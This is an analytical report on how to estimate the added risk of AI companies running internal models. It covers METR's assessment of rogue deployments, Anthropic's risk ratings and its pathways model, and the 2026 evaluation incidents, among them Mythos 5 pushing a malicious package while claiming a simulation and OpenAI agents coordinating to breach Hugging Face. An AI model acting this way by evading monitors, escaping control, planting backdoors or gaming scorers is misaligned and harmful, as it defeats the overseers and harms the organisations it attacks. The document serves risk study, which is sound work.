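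METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. But it judged that they could not hide one of significant size from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On motive, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR noted that the most advanced models had to write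 out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which should help people notice a harmful plan. The companies caught many real cases of harmful behaviour through monitoring, but the monitoring varied in quality and was not reliable against deliberate evasion.

METR also tested public models, but its executive summary draws a conclusion about internal agents without drawing a separate one about public models in the same role. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. According to 80,000 Hours, METR doesn't say whether it tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using that model internally on 24 February, eight days into the assessment period, so METR could have had access to it.

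The exercise therefore measured absolute risk, but it also gives a rough upper bound on marginal risk. If the internal agents could not make a rogue deployment robust, using them instead of a public model can't have added much risk of a robust rogue deployment at that time. The exercise gives no such bound for small rogue deployments. The internal models may still have added little risk of these, because starting one mostly takes ordinary engineering skills and an employee's permissions, and public models already showed the relevant kind of cheating. Only a test of public models with the same permissions could confirm that.

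METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the pilot without METR disclosing it, and that the companies could redact non-public facts about themselves. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but the findings may not apply to developers that did not take part, because a company with worse results could easily have withdrawn.

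The findings are also dated. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. No second report on the four companies had appeared by the end of November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is not a substitute, because it covers one company and concentrates on the speed of AI research.

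### Anthropic's rating in April

Anthropic has published several ratings of this risk for its own models. They are verbal, with no probabilities attached.

| Published in 2026 | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

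The June rating first appeared as "low" in one place, which Anthropic corrected on 25 June to match the rest of the document.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April document, uses the same two factors as the formula above. To estimate how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt something harmful, Anthropic uses alignment tests, a pilot of internal use, monitoring of the model's training data and experience with earlier models. To estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, it tests its own monitoring and security and the model's ability to act covertly.

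Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and said its monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6, both of which should have reduced the risk. It still rated the risk higher, because the model was far more capable and staff gave it more autonomy. The model couldn't manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider them dangerous at this level of capability, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

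The rating "higher than for previous models" is close to a statement of marginal risk. The previous models included Opus 4.6, which was public, so a reader can infer that Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview added some risk, though the size of the increase is unknown. The rating also doesn't separate the effect of the model itself from the effects of changes in its autonomy and the monitoring around it.

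Anthropic also changed which harms it counted. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April update excluded "honest mistakes". If the February rating reflected some risk from mistakes, the risk from misalignment rose by more than the increase between the two ratings.

Part of Anthropic's case is that none of its earlier models had shown signs of coherent, dangerous goals in heavy use, and that it had developed Mythos Preview in a similar way. But the gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before. Any company that relies on experience with public models will face the same problem, because an internal model that is further ahead could add more risk, and experience with public models is a weaker guide to how it will behave.

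### The August risk model

By August, Anthropic had developed a more formal method. The new report covers its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises the report's main claims in his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic wants to estimate the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards don't prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for Claude. The estimate has four steps.

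1. Anthropic divides the total into three parts: misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm in some other way, and misalignment that a person or an AI engineers on purpose.
2. It divides the first part again, into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (present across a wide range of inputs), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.
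3. It breaks each of these into three factors: chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.
4. It argues for a verbal rating of the factors, and combines them into an overall rating.

The eight pathways include sandbagging on or undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code or poisoning future models' training data, and escaping the company's control. Two concern harm at other AI developers and in major governments. The approximate ratings for naturally arising misalignment in these pathways are as follows.

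| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic has seen misaligned behavior in its models, but judges that most of it is excessive effort to complete a task. Pervasive misalignment would be much worse, and safeguards might not stop it, so Anthropic's argument depends on it being very unlikely. Anthropic reasons that it would have noticed signs of pervasive misalignment during training, testing or internal use.

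That reasoning depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that would expose them. Finding no misalignment is good evidence that there is none only if the model can't hide it. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

Even a little doubt about this claim can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk is 0.01 percentage points if the models lack strong covert capabilities and 1 percentage point if they have them. With a 1% chance that they have them, the overall risk is about 0.02 points. With a 5% chance, it is about 0.06 points. The estimated risk triples because the company is less sure of its evidence, even though the models are the same.

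According to Mowshowitz, the individual claims led Anthropic to rate the risk from the listed pathways "very low", but it settled on "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The move from "very low" to "low" therefore doesn't measure what Model 2 added to Mythos 5, or what either added to a public model.

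Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating but finds several of the arguments weak. He doubts that the eight pathways cover everything that could go wrong, since a company that prepares only for the dangers it lists has not tested itself against a surprise. He also objects that the threat model concentrates on deliberate harm, when an agent may cause serious damage as a side effect of pursuing another goal. This second objection matters for comparisons with public models because incidental damage could grow if a company gives a stronger agent longer tasks and less supervision.

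Anthropic could use the method to isolate the difference from public models by filling in the table twice, once for Model 2 and once for its best public model with the same permissions, and comparing the results. Fable 5 would be a convenient baseline because it is public and shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic has already analysed. The continuity argument would also be stronger than in April, because Model 2 is only slightly ahead. But the August report gives Mythos 5 and Model 2 one joint rating, and its separate discussion of marginal risk compares Anthropic with other developers.

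This rating has had little outside scrutiny. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but it covers only the August report's section on automated research. Two more internal models have finished training since the August report's cut-off date, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

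### What the incidents of 2026 add

The incidents behind Anthropic's new rating are a different kind of evidence, because agents took harmful actions against real organisations. All happened during evaluations, not while agents did ordinary work for staff. They still belong in an estimate of added risk, because a company with a more dangerous model also has to test it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had each breached a real organisation during cybersecurity evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. A configuration mistake had given the models access to the internet. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest breach took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July.

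One of the three was Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model for which Anthropic had published a system card by mid-May. The earliest breach may have happened before Opus 4.7 was released. Mythos 5 was never public, but a version with the same weights and added safeguards was later released as Fable 5. The third was an unreleased model, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) also reports.

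The configuration mistake created the opportunity in all three cases. Since Opus 4.7 also breached an organisation, the capabilities that Anthropic kept from the public were not necessary for this kind of harm. A company with only its public models could have had a similar incident if it had made the same mistake.

Capability and motive may still explain how far each model went. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, where Python programmers download most of their add-on software. The package ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but its environment contained clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer and let the model continue, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still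 took offensive actions.

This experiment tests motive while keeping the opportunity fixed, as a comparison with a public model requires. Anthropic published the transcript, so other researchers could give public models the same situation and count how often they stop. They would need to interpret the result with some caution, because a model that continues a transcript full of another model's attacks may behave differently from one that started the task itself.

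The number of breaches can't show which model is more dangerous. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, so three breaches amount to about one in 47,000. If Opus 4.7 accounted for 100,000 of the runs and the unreleased model for 1,000, one breach each would make the unreleased model's rate a hundred times higher. If those run counts were swapped, Opus 4.7's rate would be a hundred times higher. In its letter, Casar's office asks Anthropic which models and evaluation types the 141,006 runs covered. Without that breakdown, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate each model's rate. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

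The breaches also weaken the August risk model's assumption that Anthropic would notice repeated misbehaviour. Mowshowitz points out that the company found them only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. However, the models don't seem to have hidden what they were doing; the transcripts contained the evidence, but no one had looked. A company can fix this kind of gap in monitoring more easily than it can fix a model that hides its intentions, but the gap still allowed harm.

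The events at OpenAI were larger. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which fits its earlier finding that agents overreach to complete a task rather than to gain lasting power.

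The agents were running in OpenAI's own evaluation system, which no customer can access, so this was internal use whether or not the public could buy the same model. The agents could reach Hugging Face and work together because isolation failed. But hundreds of agents still had to coordinate and attack successfully, and weaker models might have failed at either. To measure how much the model's capability contributed, OpenAI would have to repeat the evaluation under proper isolation, with a simulated target, using both the original model and the strongest model that was public in July.

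METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the attack alongside patterns across the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). Two companies' evaluations led to attacks on real organisations within a few months. This points to a weakness in how companies run such tests, since one unusually dangerous model could not explain both.

Whether the risk comes from the model or its configuration also affects what a company should do next. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack, Axios reported in August. Such a pause removes only the risk that the newest models add, while repairing the isolation reduces the risk from every model the company tests, including those already public.

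## Measuring the effect on the speed of AI research

The third pathway to a catastrophe, faster AI research, leaves less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company using the best public model would need 12 months to build a system that can design a new biological weapon. If the company's internal model makes research 20% faster, it would need only 10. Some economic models predict a far larger effect, with many years of progress compressed into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

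Preparation may not speed up as much as AI research does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety is harder to measure than capability, so safety research may be harder to automate, and that institutions already take years to respond to a new technology. They also describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This gap could grow because automated researchers produce more code and experiments for people to check, while the company may employ fewer people who know the code well enough to find mistakes. It could also shrink, because AI agents leave detailed logs and can help monitor one another.

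By Anthropic's figures for August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a human. Whether 50 is enough depends on how good the automated filter is.

Faster research can also widen the gap between internal and public models, even if the company releases each model as promptly as before. If time horizons double every four months, a six-month lead makes the internal model's horizon 2.8 times as long as the public one's. If progress were twice as fast, with horizons doubling every two months, the same lead would make it 8 times as long.

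### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for automated research that a company can meet in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

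Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. In a normal year, a developer might use 3 times as much computing power for training and make its algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold increase in effective scale. At double the rate, the developer makes two years of progress in one:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic warns that doubling the pace of AI progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and its example shows why. Algorithmic efficiency and computing power each normally grow 3-fold in a year, so effective scale grows 9-fold, and doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth. If faster researchers double the rate of progress in algorithms, efficiency rises 9-fold in a year while computing power still grows 3-fold. Effective scale then rises 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold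 with the same growth in computing power, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold in a year, which is three years of normal progress in algorithms.

Doubling researchers' output probably wouldn't double progress in algorithms either. Researchers have to test ideas in experiments, which need computing power, and good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Speeding up one stage also shifts the bottleneck to another. At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it four times as fast would make the whole project only 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

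The threshold also requires a judgment about causes. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one apparent jump in capability might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that a company can't sustain. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

### What companies measure now

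The most prominent measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large chunks under close direction. It isn't fully autonomous in any area measured.

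Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records and used its own models to make the ratings. A model that overrates AI's contribution would inflate the index, so human raters should check a sample.

Even an accurate index wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and starts from the common observation that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit. If the work that Claude leads used to fill 5% of researchers' time, handing it all over would free only that 5%. Anthropic's public models also improved between February and August, so staff might have reached part of the 26% without any internal model.

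Surveys address speed more directly, but their results vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Charnock and colleagues cite an average gain of 4 times among Anthropic's staff using Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of such gains hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear.

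A small survey carried much of the weight in Anthropic's February *Risk Report*, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. Because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which is separate from its later review of the August report, criticises the survey on several grounds:

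- The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and afterwards four chose the lowest option and one never answered directly. It did not contact the people whose answers had implied low risk.
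- The survey introduced itself as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

METR also objected to the argument itself. AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing every researcher if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. A model that only the company uses has no record of public use, so the same survey would be much weaker support for a claim about an internal model.

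Spending on AI also partly indicates how much researchers rely on it. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rises from about $150 in early July to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he's right, the internal model changed how researchers worked within weeks. But spending can also rise because a model costs more to run or because people leave agents running for longer, so the chart doesn't show that the amount of research quadrupled too.

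Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators and recommend using them together because none is reliable alone. Companies could adapt several of them to compare an internal model with a public one.

| Indicator | What it can show | How to compare the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Give both models the same tasks |
| Human–AI teams against humans alone and AI alone | How much people and AI each contribute | Add teams that use the public model |
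| Staff estimates of productivity | Which kinds of work feel faster | Ask about each model separately |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Whether oversight keeps up | Compare defect rates by model, under the same review |
| Share of computing power used to run AI internally | How much the company relies on AI | Report internal and public models separately |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast algorithms are improving | Difficult, because each company has only one history |

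Charnock and colleagues ask for a version of the fifth comparison, the share of internal AI use that runs on internal models. This would show which model staff prefer, but not how much more it helps them. Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety in one week of July. For research done by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort.

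Most of this information is voluntary and patchy, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, observes.

### Comparing staff who use each model

Companies now use most of these measures to compare today's research with research done without AI, or with research from a few months earlier, when AI played a smaller role. Anthropic's threshold explicitly uses a world without significant AI contributions as its baseline. Such comparisons are a sensible way to detect a large change in the pace of AI progress, but marginal risk depends on how much faster staff work with the internal model than with the best public one.

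One published figure comes closer to this comparison. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice of the next step in research sessions at Anthropic beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025, when the best model was Opus 4.5, and 64% in April 2026, when it was Mythos Preview. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which was public by then, would have given a better estimate of what Mythos Preview added. Better choices also don't translate directly into a rate of progress.

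The most direct way to measure how much more an internal model speeds up research than the strongest public model is a randomised trial inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues call for a trial that measures the productivity benefit of extra capability, which is what separates an internal model from a public one. Before starting a task, a researcher describes it and estimates how long it will take. The company then randomly assigns them the internal model or the strongest public one, with the same software, permissions and computing power in either case. The company records the time taken, and reviewers judge the quality of the work without knowing which model was used.

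Suppose such a trial, with some tasks done without AI, finds that research runs 1.5 times as fast with the internal model and 1.3 times as fast with the public one. In six months, the company makes as much progress as it would make without AI in 9.0 months. With the public model it would make 7.8 months' worth. At the pace the company would keep up with the public model, the internal model therefore adds

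6 × (1.5 ÷ 1.3 − 1) ≈ 0.9 months of progress

Comparing the internal model with no AI would show a gain of 3 months. The gain over the public model depends heavily on how fast research runs with the public model, which companies rarely measure. The internal model would add 0.4 months if research ran 1.4 times as fast with the public model as with no AI, and 1.5 months if it ran 1.2 times as fast.

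A difference this small takes many tasks to detect, because task times vary so much. Suppose the natural logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 1, so that a task can easily take nearly three times as long as a typical one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the trial needs

n ≈ 15.7 × 1² ÷ (ln 1.5 − ln 1.3)² ≈ 770 tasks with each model

If the researchers' own time estimates predict enough of the variation to halve the standard deviation, about 190 tasks per model are enough. A hundred researchers could complete these by doing four tasks each. This is much easier than recruiting novices for a laboratory trial, because the participants are already at work and the tasks need doing anyway. Half the tasks go to the weaker model, so the company's output falls during the trial, by about 7% in the example.

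Timing individual tasks leaves out some bottlenecks. If people finish their code sooner but then wait for the same reviewers or computers, the company gains less than the trial suggests. The trial could also miss part of the benefit, because people with a stronger model may take on projects they otherwise wouldn't have tried. And if both models do easy tasks equally well, a trial that contains only easy tasks would find little difference between them.

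Assigning whole teams to either the internal or the public model for a month or more captures more of these effects. The teams need equal budgets for experiments, and the company should report the results for safety teams separately. But even a large developer has few comparable teams, and they share code. If a team with the internal model improves the company's training software, the teams with the public model benefit too, which shrinks the measured difference. A company could run the task trial for each major new model and the team trial less often, to check how much the time saved on tasks speeds up research.

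### When the gains compound

The 0.9 months assume that the internal model's advantage stays the same for six months. But faster research produces a better model, which may speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues examined when this feedback becomes a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. In their simplified version, this happens if

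return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The acceleration sustains itself only if the product of the three factors exceeds 1. The second factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reported gains among AI engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, which is too low, although they think the feedback has been getting stronger.

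To illustrate the threshold, suppose that each time algorithms become twice as efficient, further improvements become twice as hard to find. With constant staff and computing power and no feedback from AI, the rate of progress halves with every doubling of efficiency. With feedback of 0.6, it falls by about 24% per doubling, and with feedback of 1.2, it rises by about 15%.

This matters for marginal risk because it determines how a lead gained from using an internal model changes over time. Below the threshold, the lead tends to shrink under these assumptions, because the company that is ahead has harder problems left to solve. Above it, the lead grows, and a six-month trial could greatly underestimate what the internal model eventually adds.

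Outsiders can also use the 9% figure to make a rough estimate when no company has run a trial. The 42-day lead converted earlier, worth about 1.7 points on the index, would make research about 16% more productive, close to the 15% advantage in the worked example. The six-month lead, worth about 7.5 points, would make it about 90% more productive. These estimates have all the weaknesses of the surveys they are based on.

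The conclusion that feedback is too weak depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a more recent estimate of a 10-fold yearly increase. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the required gain per index point from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9% and reverses the conclusion. The required gain could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and if research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower. In a July note for METR (2026), two members of the group called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

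The speed of the feedback depends on both its strength and the delay before a better model makes research more productive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both. Internal deployment shortens the delay because staff can use a model before the company has prepared it for release.

An acceleration can also end. If AI improves only some parts of training, the other parts eventually become the bottleneck. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

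Cunningham and colleagues add that progress may be narrow, with models improving quickly at optimising algorithms but much more slowly at tasks where success is harder to check or data are scarce. An internal model that makes AI research twice as fast could therefore bring forward dangerous skills in cybersecurity by more than those in biology, because a program can often check whether a cyberattack worked, while in biology someone has to run the experiment.

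## Combining the evidence into an estimate of added risk

Tests and trials measure how much more an internal model can do than a public one. To calculate marginal risk, an analyst also has to estimate how often people or agents would attempt something catastrophic, how often safeguards would stop them, and how much harm would follow. The marginal risk for each pathway is the expected harm with the internal deployment minus the expected harm in the baseline.

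Expected harm is the average over everything that could happen, weighted by how likely it is. For misuse and for the model's own actions, it is the product of five factors:

expected yearly harm = people or agents with access × chance that each makes an attempt × chance that the attempt would succeed without safeguards × chance that the safeguards fail to stop it × size of the harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version for cyberattacks and biological weapons, multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. It does this for each type of attack, once with AI and once without, and adds up the differences. For internal deployment, the second calculation should assume the strongest public model instead of no AI.

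For faster research, the analyst compares expected harm over several years instead of using this product, because nobody has to attempt anything. Suppose a new capability carries a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe until defences are ready, and the internal model brings that capability forward by 0.9 months, as in the earlier example. If the defences arrive on the same date either way, the added risk is 0.5% × 0.9 ÷ 12, or about 0.04 percentage points. If the defences also arrive 0.9 months sooner, the added risk is zero.

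### A worked example with insiders

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company lets 2,000 people use an internal model with its safeguards off. Each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of attempting a catastrophic attack, so the company can expect 0.02 attempts a year, or one every 50 years. An attempt's chance of success depends on the model and its safeguards:

| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
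|---|---|---|
| Strongest public model | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Internal model | 1% | 6% |

In the baseline, the same people have only the public model with its safeguards on. The added yearly probability of a catastrophe is therefore

2,000 × 1/100,000 × (6% − 0.5%) = 0.0011

or about 1.1 in 1,000. This assumes that no open-weight model would help an attacker more than the public product does. If one gave a 1% chance of success, the difference would be 5 points instead of 5.5.

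The example also assumes that people make the same number of attempts with either model. If the stronger model led 50% more people to make an attempt, the chance per person would rise to 1.5 in 100,000 and the added probability to 1.7 in 1,000.

The attempt rate is the least certain input. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report how they vet staff, how often staff break security rules, and how many people they have flagged as possible insider threats. These records may show that one company is more careful than another, but they don't reveal how often an employee would attempt mass murder. Changing only this input gives very different results:

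| Yearly chance that one person makes an attempt | Added yearly probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 90 |

The analyst multiplies the probability by the harm from a successful attack to get expected harm. If every success caused $1 billion of damage, the deployment would add about $1.1 million of expected harm a year. If one success in a hundred caused $1 trillion instead, and the rest still caused $1 billion, the figure would be about $12 million. Those rare cases would account for nine-tenths of it, so an estimate based on a typical attack can miss most of the expected harm.

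### Dividing the added risk among capability, safeguards and access

The internal deployment raises an attempt's chance of success from 0.5% to 6%, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. How much of this increase the analyst attributes to the model's greater capability depends on whether the analyst switches models or removes the safeguards first. Switching to the internal model with the safeguards still on raises the chance to 1%, so capability accounts for 0.5 points and removing the safeguards accounts for the other 5. If the analyst removes the safeguards first, the chance rises to 1.5%, and switching models then raises it to 6%, so capability accounts for 4.5 points and removing the safeguards accounts for 1.

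Neither order is more correct, because most of the increase comes from the combination of capability and safeguards. A company could make its new model look almost harmless by reporting only the first calculation. Averaging the results from the two orders gives 2.5 points for capability and 3 for safeguards. This average over all possible orders is called a Shapley value.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the increase in cyberattack damage from AI among the factors that cause it. It applies them to the logarithm of the risk, which suits factors that multiply. If AI doubles the number of attacks and triples their chance of success, damage rises sixfold. On a log scale, the doubling accounts for 39% of the increase, whichever change comes first. In the insider example, the split depends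 on the order even on a log scale, because the better model doubles the chance of success with safeguards on but quadruples it with them off.

Access, the change from nobody having the company's own version to all 2,000 people having it, can count as a third cause. Extra capability and missing safeguards add no risk until somebody can use the model, so access accounts for some of the risk that would otherwise be attributed to them. Averaged over all six orders in which the three causes can be added, access accounts for 2.1 points, missing safeguards for 1.8 and extra capability for 1.6.

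Such shares are useful for summarising a risk but less so for reducing it. For that, the company should calculate what each practical change would achieve by itself:

| Change | Added yearly probability | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 in 1,000 | |
| Turn the safeguards on for everyone | 0.1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Use the public model, with safeguards off | 0.2 in 1,000 | 82% |
| Give 200 people the version without safeguards and everyone else the version with them | 0.2 in 1,000 | 82% |

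The reductions add up to far more than 100% because they overlap. Once the company has made one of these changes, the others achieve much less. The last option may be the most attractive, since everyone keeps the stronger model and testers can still test it without refusals.

### Ratios and differences

The insider's chance of success is 12 times as high with the internal model as in the baseline, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. The ratio and the difference can move in opposite directions. For example, an attacker's chance of success last year might have been 2% with the public model and 4% with the internal one. If better safeguards cut these to 0.5% and 2% this year, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4, but the difference falls from 2 percentage points to 1.5, so the internal model adds less risk than it did last year.

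Ratios are also misleading when an analyst compares pathways. Suppose an internal model raises one yearly risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and another from 1% to 1.2%. The first risk grows tenfold and the second by only a fifth, but the second increase adds more than 200 times as much probability. Marginal risk is a difference, so a ratio is useful only together with the baseline risk.

### When pathways share a cause

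A company can add the expected harms from different pathways into one total, even if the pathways share a cause, as long as it counts each harm only once. If an insider steals the weights and a terrorist group uses them to make a weapon, that harm belongs under theft or misuse, but not both.

Adding the probabilities of outcomes that can occur together overstates the chance that at least one occurs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an internal model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that such a model would have a 50% chance of sabotaging safety research, a 50% chance of copying its weights, and a 50% chance of corrupting its successor. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5%, and the sum is 1.5%. But all three depend on the hidden goal existing, so the chance that it leads to at least one can't exceed 1%. If the outcomes are independent of one another when the goal exists, that chance is about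 0.9%.

Copies of a model also share causes of misbehavior, which employees mostly don't. If 30,000 agents each have a one in a million chance per year of making a serious attempt, the expected number of attempts per year is 0.03. If the agents behave independently, the chance of at least one attempt is about 3%. If a shared flaw means that either all of them make the attempt or none do, the chance is one in a million, but the company would face 30,000 attempts at once. Its safeguards might easily stop a single agent but fail against thousands.

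Shared causes matter even more when an analyst multiplies factors within a pathway. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent. If both rely on the same monitoring model, they may miss the same attacks, and together could miss as many as 10%.

### Harm that outlasts the lead

A yearly estimate can leave out harm that happens later, especially from stolen weights. The earlier formula for theft compared the stolen model with the best alternative at a single point in time, so the analyst has to extend it to cover every month until public models catch up:

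added harm from theft = chance of theft × total, over all later months, of (harm with the stolen model − harm with the best alternative available by then)

Suppose someone steals the weights on the first day of internal use. At first the stolen model adds 0.2 percentage points a month to the chance of a catastrophe. The added risk falls steadily to zero over a year as public models improve, for a total of 1.2 points. An analyst who counted only the risk during a 42-day lead like Mythos Preview's would get about 0.26 points, just over a fifth of the total.

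The estimate for the decision to start using the model should include all 1.2 points. Once the theft has happened, switching the model off can't prevent any of that harm, so the remaining harm no longer counts towards the marginal risk of continued use. It should still count towards absolute risk.

Harm from sabotage can last even longer. If an internal model plants a hidden flaw in its successor, improvements in public models don't remove it. The flaw can cause harm until someone finds it, and later models may inherit it.

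### Filling in the unknown numbers

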